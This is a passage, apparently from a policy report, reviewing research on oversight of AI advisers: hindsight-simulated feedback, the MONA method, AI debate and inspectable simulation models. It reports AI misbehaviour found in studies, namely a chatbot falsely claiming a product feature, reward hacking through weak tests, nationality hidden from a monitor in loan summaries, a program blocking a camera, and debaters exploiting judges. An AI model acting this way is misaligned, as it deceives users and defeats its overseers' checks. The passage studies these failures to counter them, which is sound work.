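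Schötz's critique would be much harder to automate. A program can easily calculate the correlation between regions, but somebody has to realise that the method depends on it. Kotz and colleagues had not realised this, and an AI system that learned its methods from published papers might repeat the omission in every analysis it wrote. An AI reviewer trained on the same papers might approve those analyses.

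The retracted paper also attracted unusual attention. It was the second most mentioned climate paper in the media in 2024, and its projected loss for 2100 was about three times those of similar earlier studies. An error that had raised a projected loss from 6 to 8 percent would probably have gone unnoticed. The ministry should therefore have specialists fully replicate some analyses chosen at random, whatever their results. If 5 percent of the 1,000 analyses contained a serious error, a sample of 50 would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one. Finding one would alert the ministry to the problem, but most of the faulty analyses would still be among the other 950.

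If an analysis goes straight from an AI system to a ministry, there is no journal to receive complaints about it. The ministry would have to name someone to receive them, set a deadline for a reply, and tell everyone who uses the analysis as soon as a serious complaint arrives.

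## Feedback on AI advice before and after its consequences

Officials who rate an AI's advice as soon as they hear it have to guess what it will lead to. If they wait to see what happens, they have evidence, but they may not know which of many decisions caused it. The timing matters most when developers also use the ratings to train the AI.

### A drought plan that costs money first

Suppose a river brings a farming region 100 units of water a year for nine years, then a drought cuts the flow to 10 units in the tenth. Each unit withheld from farms in a normal year costs them 1 million dollars, because they give up their least valuable crops. Each unit they lack in the drought costs them 3 million dollars, because orchards die. An AI adviser could recommend delivering all the water every year, or storing 10 units each normal year in a reservoir that starts empty. The reservoir would then hold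 90 units when the drought arrives, exactly enough to replace the missing water.

The region could also make the drought look cheap by delivering all the water and, in year three, ending its surveys of farms that have no wells of their own. The orchards would still die, but the region would record only 50 million dollars of the damage.

| Plan | Cost in year 1 ($ million) | Real cost over ten years | Recorded cost over ten years |
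|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 0 | 270 | 270 |
| Store 10 units a year | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Deliver everything and drop the survey | 0 | 270 | 50 |

Storing water is by far the best plan, but it looks worst in year one. After ten years, the records favour dropping the survey.

### Blame after a bad result

Even an official who waits ten years and gets an accurate figure for the cost of the drought still has to work out which advice was at fault. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem by analysing how 26 video game players aged 18 to 39 played a naval computer game.

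Each player commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against an enemy carrier. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how many aircraft to send to defend the carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser suggested a number for defence and another a number for attack. Aircraft flew for at most two minutes and could not take off again, so an early launch left fewer for later. The score depended on how much damage each carrier took. Players saw a running score during the game and a final score at the end, but the running score didn't show which earlier decision had caused a loss. Each person played six games.

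The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored best when they waited and sent aircraft gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less, so a player who had followed both advisers and lost should mainly have changed the defence.

Players changed their strategies after bad games, especially those who had put most of their aircraft into the attack or had launched their defence all at once. They moved towards defence more after heavy losses than after big wins, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. There was no clear difference between milder wins and losses. But many players who lost kept the same defence and launched their attack later instead, which was much less common after good games. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser's part of the plan.

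That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the researchers inferred blame from the players' moves. After each game they asked the players whether either adviser had given bad advice, but they did not analyse the answers. A player who delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve may have correctly suspected the defence and chosen a poor remedy, an explanation that Parakh and Feigh find plausible. No group got immediate feedback or had only one adviser, so the experiment can't show that either the delay or the second adviser caused the mistakes. Low scores were also most common in the hardest games, and the game after a hard one was always easier, so some players may have just adapted to a weaker enemy.

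Still, the pattern resembles the Beer Game, whose players blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused. The drought official would have less to learn from than either group, with one result in ten years instead of six in about an hour. That result also depends on luck. If a drought in year ten had only a 50 percent chance, delivering everything would cost 135 million dollars on average and storing water 90 million. Storing would be the better choice, but half the time the year would be wet, and storing water would seem to the official to have cost 90 million dollars for no benefit.

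### Why instant ratings reward optimism

Rating the advice immediately avoids the wait, but turns the rating into a forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this is a problem for training. They start with the total benefit that a person gets after taking advice:

*U* = *r*₀ + *γ* × *r*₁ + *γ*² × *r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the benefit in the first period, *r*₁ the benefit in the next, and so on. The constant *γ*, a little below 1, discounts later benefits. Nobody knows *U* when the advice arrives, so a rater has to estimate it. Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates:

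- Foresight value is the *U* that a person expects, given what they believe after hearing the advice.
- Hindsight value is the *U* that a separate model of the world predicts.

An adviser can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the person more optimistic. In the drought case, it could recommend delivering everything and assure the official that severe droughts won't happen again. The official would rate this advice highly, and training on that rating would make such assurances more common. Exaggerating the benefits of storing water would also raise the rating, so the bias doesn't always favour the plan with the fewest drawbacks at first.

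### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a likely outcome before asking for a rating:

1. The AI adviser talks to a customer.
2. The customer makes a decision.
3. A computer model simulates what happens next.
4. The rater sees the result and judges the advice.
5. Developers train the adviser on these judgements.

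Developers can keep the adviser's sales pitch out of the simulator's input. The adviser then gains nothing by raising false hopes, because the simulated television will lack the promised feature whatever the adviser said.

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that helped people choose products, restaurants and online courses. Each choice had three options, and the chatbot could see features that the customer could not. A larger AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator during training. In a check on ten scenarios, its preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people every time. This is encouraging, but the test was small.

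The researchers also scored how good each purchase really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the two that had it cost 1,438 and 1,860 dollars, so buying the first would score 1 and the second 0.77. A chatbot trained on instant ratings recommended a third television at 1,010 dollars and falsely claimed that it had 8K resolution, although its listing did not specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one at 1,438 dollars.

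The results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, show how far satisfaction and real benefit can diverge in the shopping task:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Instant ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. The participants rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

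| | Chatbot trained on instant ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would think the chatbots were equally good. The result is strong evidence that instant ratings can miss a large difference in quality, at least for small models and simple purchases. However, the participants didn't spend their own money, and they chose from prepared questions and answers in a session of about five minutes.

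### Second thoughts outside the laboratory

In the follow-up *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who were using AI systems for their own purposes. A browser extension asked them to rate chatbot conversations, then asked again when they received a related email, on average 44 hours later. Across the 71 conversations that people rated twice, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it no longer applied. The study is exploratory, and most conversations were about homework. Trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.045), which could easily happen by chance with five tests.

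*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a much larger sample, more than 500,000 interactions that users of the AI system Claude had marked with a thumb up or down. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that users had acted on such advice, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, and often regretted it. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, so the consequences lowered ratings only when users noticed that something had gone wrong.

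Bias in users' ratings does not necessarily carry over directly into training. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a standard preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not make harmful answers much more or less common.

Users also would not think to rate some consequences of AI advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most people preferred an AI system that affirmed their views because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks of using such a system, people were less satisfied with their social lives. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a conversation could not have recorded this decline. The advice was personal, however, so the finding is only weak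 evidence about advice on water policy.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulated outcome could help a lot with the drought plan if the simulator modeled the reservoir correctly. The official would see the full reservoir and the surviving orchards before rating the plan, and so would not have to work out in their head how a stock grows, which people do badly.

When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator in the shopping experiment with the chatbot's own smaller model, the real benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from instant ratings. They argue that a simulator's errors do less harm than a rater's false hopes because the adviser cannot influence the simulator's errors.

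That argument addresses persuasion but not errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out the porous ground under the reservoir, through which 40 percent of the stored water seeps away each year. By the drought, the reservoir would hold about 25 units instead of 90. Those 25 units would prevent 75 million dollars of damage, less than the 90 million that storing water had cost. Every rater would still see a full reservoir in the simulator, so the adviser would learn to recommend a plan that loses money.

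Training can also turn up such errors without anyone looking for them. Suppose the adviser can choose from 100 plans that are all worthless, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically about $10 million. The best-scoring plan will appear to be worth around $25 million. Picking the highest score is enough to pick a large error, even if the adviser does nothing to deceive the simulator.

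The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see *N* further periods, the error in comparing two advisers is at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (best benefit per period − worst benefit per period) / (1 − *γ*)

This limit shrinks as *N* grows, but slowly when later years count almost as much as early ones. With *γ* = 0.97 a year, a ten-year simulation can miss up to 72 percent of the largest possible difference between two advisers, and a fifty-year simulation up to 21 percent. A simulation of the drought plan that stops after year nine would show only the costs.

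Raters may also need to see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the more expensive one, which worked as promised, so the rater had no reason to complain based on the simulated outcome. The researchers call this a failure of partial hindsight, in which the rater learns only about the chosen product. For an official, the simulation should include the plans that the adviser did not recommend.

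Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complex causes that act over a long period, and that such cases will need simulations that adapt to the situation. This limitation applies to most of the systems governments would want advice on. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but the state of a reservoir in ten years depends on farmers, weather and geology.

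### Approving each step in advance

Simulated outcomes remove the reward for false hopes, but not necessarily the reward for dropping the survey, because a simulator that reports the region's official figures would show low drought costs. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a method for this kind of problem, which they call multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. The multi-step form requires at least two actions that work together, such as cancelling a survey in year three and delivering too much water until year ten.

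In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected sum of all later rewards

so the low recorded cost in year ten makes cancelling the survey in year three more likely. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this with

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

The first term, *r*ᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, *r*ᴬ, is the overseer's non-myopic (forward-looking) approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimisation is myopic because training adjusts each action only to the reward that directly follows it.

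For the drought plan, storing 10 units has an immediate reward of −10. An official who expects a drought in year ten values those units at 30, so the total is +20, compared with 0 for delivering everything. The adviser learns to recommend storage in year one without waiting for the drought. Cancelling the survey might save 1 million dollars, but an official who wants to know about drought damage would give the cancellation a negative approval that outweighs the saving. The flattering figure in year ten comes too late to affect how the adviser is trained on the year-three decision.

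But if the official values the stored water at only 5, the total is −5, and the adviser learns to deliver everything. The official may be right to value the water at less than 10, since that is all it is worth when the chance of drought is below one in three. But if the official underestimates that chance, the adviser learns the same mistake.

### What happened in the MONA tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three artificial settings:

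| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but too easy, and poor programs that passed them | More demanding tests and better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly signalled nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
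| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third used a small program that moved boxes on a grid. In the first two, both methods had the same rewards and differed only in how training used them. In the programming task, ordinary training earned the higher reward but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back, so an overseer who compared the rewards would have chosen the worse programmer.

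The loan task shows how subtle the hacking can be. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. It then based its decision on the tone of the description, and the monitor raised almost no objections.

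Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval of the summary on its outcome, which they obtained by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task. The hidden signals returned, even though the optimisation was still short-sighted, because a summary that leaked nationality led to better-scoring decisions. They therefore criticise hindsight feedback of the kind that Liang and colleagues propose. They would rather have overseers judge each step by foresight and counter flattery with other methods, such as scalable oversight.

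The criticism is valid when an adviser can affect how people measure the outcome. It doesn't undermine the shopping results, because those chatbots gave advice in one conversation and had no survey to cancel. MONA does not protect against an adviser that wins approval in a single step by saying severe droughts are over. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve this kind of problem.

### Good plans that the overseer cannot foresee

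MONA protects against harmful plans that an overseer can't follow by not rewarding the adviser for them in training, but this means it doesn't reward excellent plans that the overseer can't follow either. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the AI system AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would not have approved it in advance. An overseer might also have rejected the learned rule for trophy walleye, which looked wrong on paper too.

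An adviser can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, an adviser that perfectly optimises the combined reward does at least as well as that expert. It can compare more actions than the expert would and choose the best at each step. But it would struggle to learn a plan whose first steps look bad to the expert and pay off only through later moves the expert would never make.

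Because of this cost, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and fix. They intended it for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

Officials could reduce this drawback by paying hydrologists to help with their approvals or by opening a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. The question has to be about the drought's real damage, not its recorded cost. Otherwise, traders who notice the cancelled survey will predict a low figure, and the official will approve the cancellation without knowing why it scores well. Officials could also simulate what would happen if the official, not the adviser, made all the later decisions. This excludes schemes that the official would be very unlikely to carry out, but not those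 that the adviser could nudge the official into completing, as the fixed copy did in the loan task.

Developers would probably also have to train a model to imitate the overseer's approval, since no official can judge millions of steps. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the box-pushing task. In the data that Farquhar's team had released, the program cheated in 91.5 percent of cases after ordinary training. With perfect approval, it did not cheat and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. With Heath's learned model of approval, the best run also had no cheating, but the program behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

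This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. Heath points out that a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Only much longer training would show whether the cheating comes back once the program can do the task.

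## AI debate on climate and COVID-19 claims

An official who must approve each step of a plan in advance is vulnerable to a persuasive AI adviser. One remedy is to have a second AI system argue against the first. In AI debate, a method of scalable oversight, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In both methods, the judge sees only arguments, not a simulated outcome.

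### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A debater with a false answer has to keep its story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise. The opponent needs to find only one flaw, and the judge needs to understand only that flaw.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. A critic says one function returns a wrong value. The program's author defends the function by citing the manual of a software library it uses. The critic replies that the manual describes a different version of the library. A judge can quickly look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

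This narrowing saves a lot of work. If an argument has ten parts, each with ten subparts that each contain ten claims, it has 1,000 claims in total. The critic chooses a part, then a subpart, then a claim, and the judge checks only that claim. This works only if the critic can tell at each step which choice leads to an error.

### Judging 121 claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on judges who already had strong beliefs about the subject. The researchers started with COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They filtered these first with GPT-4o and then by hand, keeping 121 that sounded plausible whether true or false, could be verified, and would not go out of date. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

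The researchers chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as a consultant with a randomly assigned side or as two opposing debaters. The judge could ask questions in every round. GPT-4o could cite both reliable articles and misinformation from the web, but judges could not read the sources. The judge then rated the claim again. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments in 448 sessions of each kind.

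| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 | 4.7 |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both became about seven points more accurate after debate. Debate's lead over the consultant was much larger among mainstream judges because the consultant made them less accurate, while sceptics improved with the consultant too. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

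Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50 percent."

Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with a single AI adviser, called a consultant, in 84 percent of sessions when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. In debate, judges sided with the truthful debater 70 percent of the time and with the other debater 30 percent of the time. Debate therefore roughly halved acceptance of bad advice but also reduced acceptance of good advice.

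Whether debate is better than consultancy depends on how often the adviser is right. If 90 of 100 recommendations are good and judges behave as they did here, switching from consultancy to debate would stop about three bad recommendations and cause judges to reject about twelve more good ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a bad recommendation were at least about four times the benefit of accepting a good one.

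Practice and selection may account for part of debate's lead over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges started both sets of sessions with similar accuracy, which slightly reduces this concern, but a thoughtful judge may gain more from an argument than a careless one who started at the same level.

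The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports that debate's lead was 4 to 10 percent across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4.

### AI systems as judges

Rahman and colleagues also had AI systems judge the COVID-19 debates. They gave some of these systems a persona made up of one human participant's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs.

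| Judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

GPT-4o was both the judge and the debater, so its scores are little evidence of how well weak judges can supervise strong systems. Its training data may also have included discussion of some of the claims.

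In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate but did not improve with consultancy. However, 57.6 percent appears to mean 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing by coin toss would score at least that well about 9 percent of the time. The results therefore show more clearly that debate talked people out of false beliefs than that it led them to the truth.

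The weaker AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. A government that replaced its human judges with a cheaper AI system could therefore lose the benefit of debate, and it would have to test that system to find out.

### Advice without an answer key

Researchers could score these judges because experts had already settled the claims. They could not measure how often debate leads judges to the right answer on a question nobody has settled, such as whether a fifty-year cap on pumping groundwater is the right policy. The truthful side in the COVID-19 debates also had research to cite. Two debaters arguing about the aquifer in 2076 would cite rival projections, and the judge might side with the better speaker.

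An accepted answer can also be wrong. In the summer of 2024, a debater could have cited *Nature* for the estimate that climate change would cut world income by 19 percent. Anyone scoring the debate against the published literature would have marked the judge correct for believing it. The opponent could have rerun the calculation without Uzbekistan, as critics did, and shown the judge that the loss fell to 6 percent. Debate rewards the opponent for looking for such a flaw before central banks adopt the estimate.

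Debaters can also split a recommendation into parts, some of which have known answers, such as how much rain fell on the region last year. The difficulty is that a dishonest debater chooses how to split the argument.

### A flaw that nobody can find

A standard test can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, without finding its factors. If the number is the product of two large primes, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find those factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can exploit this gap by claiming that the number is prime and splitting the claim into parts, saying that there is no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. The opponent has run the test and knows that at least one part is false, but has no practical way to find out which.

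The obfuscation problem is that a dishonest debater can easily split a false claim into parts whose flaw neither side can locate. If one of 1,000 small claims is wrong, an opponent who has to guess will find the error in one of every 1,000 debates on average. Such arguments emerged naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that debates may tend towards them in some settings.

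Policy advice can easily contain errors that a critic can detect but not locate. For example, an energy plan might rest on 5,000 cost and demand figures and arrive at a total that looks far too low. A critic with its own simple model could be confident that something is wrong without knowing which figures to challenge.

### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published a version of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

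1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into parts.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts.
3. The prover picks a part whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.
5. The prover earns more the further off the estimates were, but only if it named the direction correctly.

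If an argument has ten parts and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which one is false, the estimator can give each part a 90 percent chance of being true and still reject the whole argument, because one part is known to be false. The prover then has to point to a bad estimate. Nine times in ten it will pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so its reward is small. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from the estimator if it can't find the flaw itself.

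Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. But their bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts debaters split a claim into at a time. The factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only when *q* is small.

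An honest prover has a harder time than in ordinary debate, since a hostile estimator can cast a little doubt on every part. The prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to the parts and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the argument is *ρ*-stable when

probability of a wrong conclusion ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

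however the errors coincide. A low *ρ* means a sturdy argument. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects both.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, which gives a *ρ* of 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong. A chain of twelve causal links that must all hold has a *ρ* of 12, so the same 5 percent chance per link allows up to a 60 percent chance of error.

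*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simpler procedure. The critic can win outright by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise it picks a part of the argument at random, using probabilities from a formula, without needing to know where the lie is. Over *d* rounds of splitting, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. For three rounds, that is 1 in 64 when *ρ* is 4 and 1 in 1,728 when *ρ* is 12, so the judge has to run far more debates to be sure of a long causal chain. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it relies only on people's judgments, without information about how they reach them.

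### An outbreak that was supposed to shrink

Descriptions of coupled systems usually contain long chains of causes, which makes a high *ρ* likely. But even a short argument with a low *ρ* can go wrong. An AI adviser might recommend reopening schools during an epidemic because each infected person meets 10 people a day, infects 2 percent of them and stays infectious for 4.5 days:

new infections per infected person = 10 × 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.9

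Infection is a reinforcing loop, since every new case can cause more. If each case causes an average of 0.9 more, 1,000 new cases shrink to about 350 after ten generations. But if the three figures multiplied to get 0.9 are all really 10 percent higher, each case causes about 1.2 more, and the 1,000 cases grow to about 6,100.

Each figure would look plausible to a judge, who is unlikely to know whether people meet 10 others a day or 11. A critic who attacked only one figure would lose even if the judge agreed, because correcting it raises the result to 0.99 and the outbreak still shrinks. The prediction fails only when at least two figures are too low.

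For errors of this size, the argument easily passes the stability test, with a *ρ* of 1.5. Passing the test limits the risk only if the judge can usually tell a right figure from a wrong one. If one careless survey had a 40 percent chance of making all three figures too low, the guarantee would allow a 60 percent chance of a wrong conclusion. If the margin had been narrower, with the adviser's figures multiplying to 0.95, a single 10 percent error could have reversed the prediction, and *ρ* would have doubled to 3.

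An adviser who expects such a debate has a reason to recommend plans with more room for error. With enough restrictions to bring the result down to 0.5, the outbreak would shrink even if all three figures were really 25 percent higher. But children would miss more school, even though the original plan might have worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this kind of loss in their protocol, which rejects correct but unstable arguments because it can't tell them from false ones.

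Combining the parts is a harder problem. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on a simple rule for doing so and that people can easily verify it. Multiplying the three figures gives the right answer only if they stay the same. When cases fall, people may relax and meet 13 others a day instead of 10, which raises the result to 1.17 and restarts the outbreak, even though all three figures were correct when the adviser measured them. To object to the rule, the judge would have to notice that fewer cases lead to more contacts, which takes the mental simulation that debate was meant to spare them. Judges who believe that a stock moves like its inflow could approve a wrong rule without hesitation.

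### One objection that the judge can check

A good critic could tell the judge what happens if people start meeting 13 others a day, and the judge would need only one multiplication to see the problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a single objection of this sort provides most of debate's benefit, at least in programming and logic.

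In the researchers' version of debate, one AI system solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic based on the same model can agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct, and the researchers can check the verdict automatically. In consultancy, the judge sees only the defence. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

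| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

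Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had little or no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised the debate.

The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes one case in which a critic's correct objection changed the judge's verdict and one in which it did not. In the first, a program was supposed to build a branching diagram with a requested total size. The judge retraced the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that a diagram with three points has a total of at least 5, yet the program would accept a request for 3. The judge confirmed this through its own reasoning and changed its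 verdict. In the second case, a critic correctly noted that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge wrongly concluded that the program had a special rule for zero and dismissed the objection.

Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. An overseer could therefore get most of the benefit of a full debate by asking a second AI system for one independent critique, which also costs less.

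Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and earlier results were less favorable to debate. In tests of coding and reasoning, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate on a sample of problems with known answers before using it, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the claims it is given. For policy advice, the nearest substitute for such problems would be a simulator or past cases. Elasky and colleagues have not shown that debate works for research plans or other tasks without clear answers.

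### Debate in training

Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading laboratory that uses such protocols in production, but related ideas have been used in training. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

Carro and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2026 that trained AI systems through debate. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on another AI system's ratings. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. If officials were the judges, debaters could exploit the mistaken belief that carbon dioxide levels fall as soon as emissions do.

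## AI advisers that build models people can inspect

An AI debate gives an official only two sets of arguments to base a decision on. An AI adviser could also provide a simulation model that the official or anyone else can open, change and rerun. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) argue in *BEAMS* that people cannot use AI responsibly on social problems unless it explicitly builds simulation models.

The case for having AI advisers build inspectable models is strongest for advice like the fifty-year pumping cap. An AI system can write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation, and an official who doubts it can only ask for more explanation. If the system builds a model, the official can run standard tests on it, such as setting rainfall to zero, and critics can dispute a particular number or an arrow in the model's diagram.

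The requirement is too strict for some other advice, since people can decide whether to trust an adviser that forecasts next month's water demand by checking its past forecasts. Schoenberg also works for isee systems, which sells modelling software, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

### From a paragraph to a running model

Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave AI systems two real university exams in *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*. One question describes a forest. Each year, 75 percent of the mature trees produce about 800 seeds each, and one seed in 10,000 grows into a young tree. Young trees take ten years on average to mature, and mature trees live another 20.

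An AI system can turn this paragraph into advice in five steps:

1. It draws a causal diagram with three variables: new trees per year, young trees and mature trees. New trees form a reinforcing loop and deaths a balancing one.
2. It writes the equations. New trees per year are 0.75 × 800 × 1/10,000 = 0.06 for each mature tree. A tenth of the young trees mature each year, and a twentieth of the mature trees die.
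3. A computer runs the equations from a starting point, here 1,000 young and 3,000 mature trees.
4. A program calculates how much each feedback loop contributes to the change at each moment. One method for this is called Loops That Matter.
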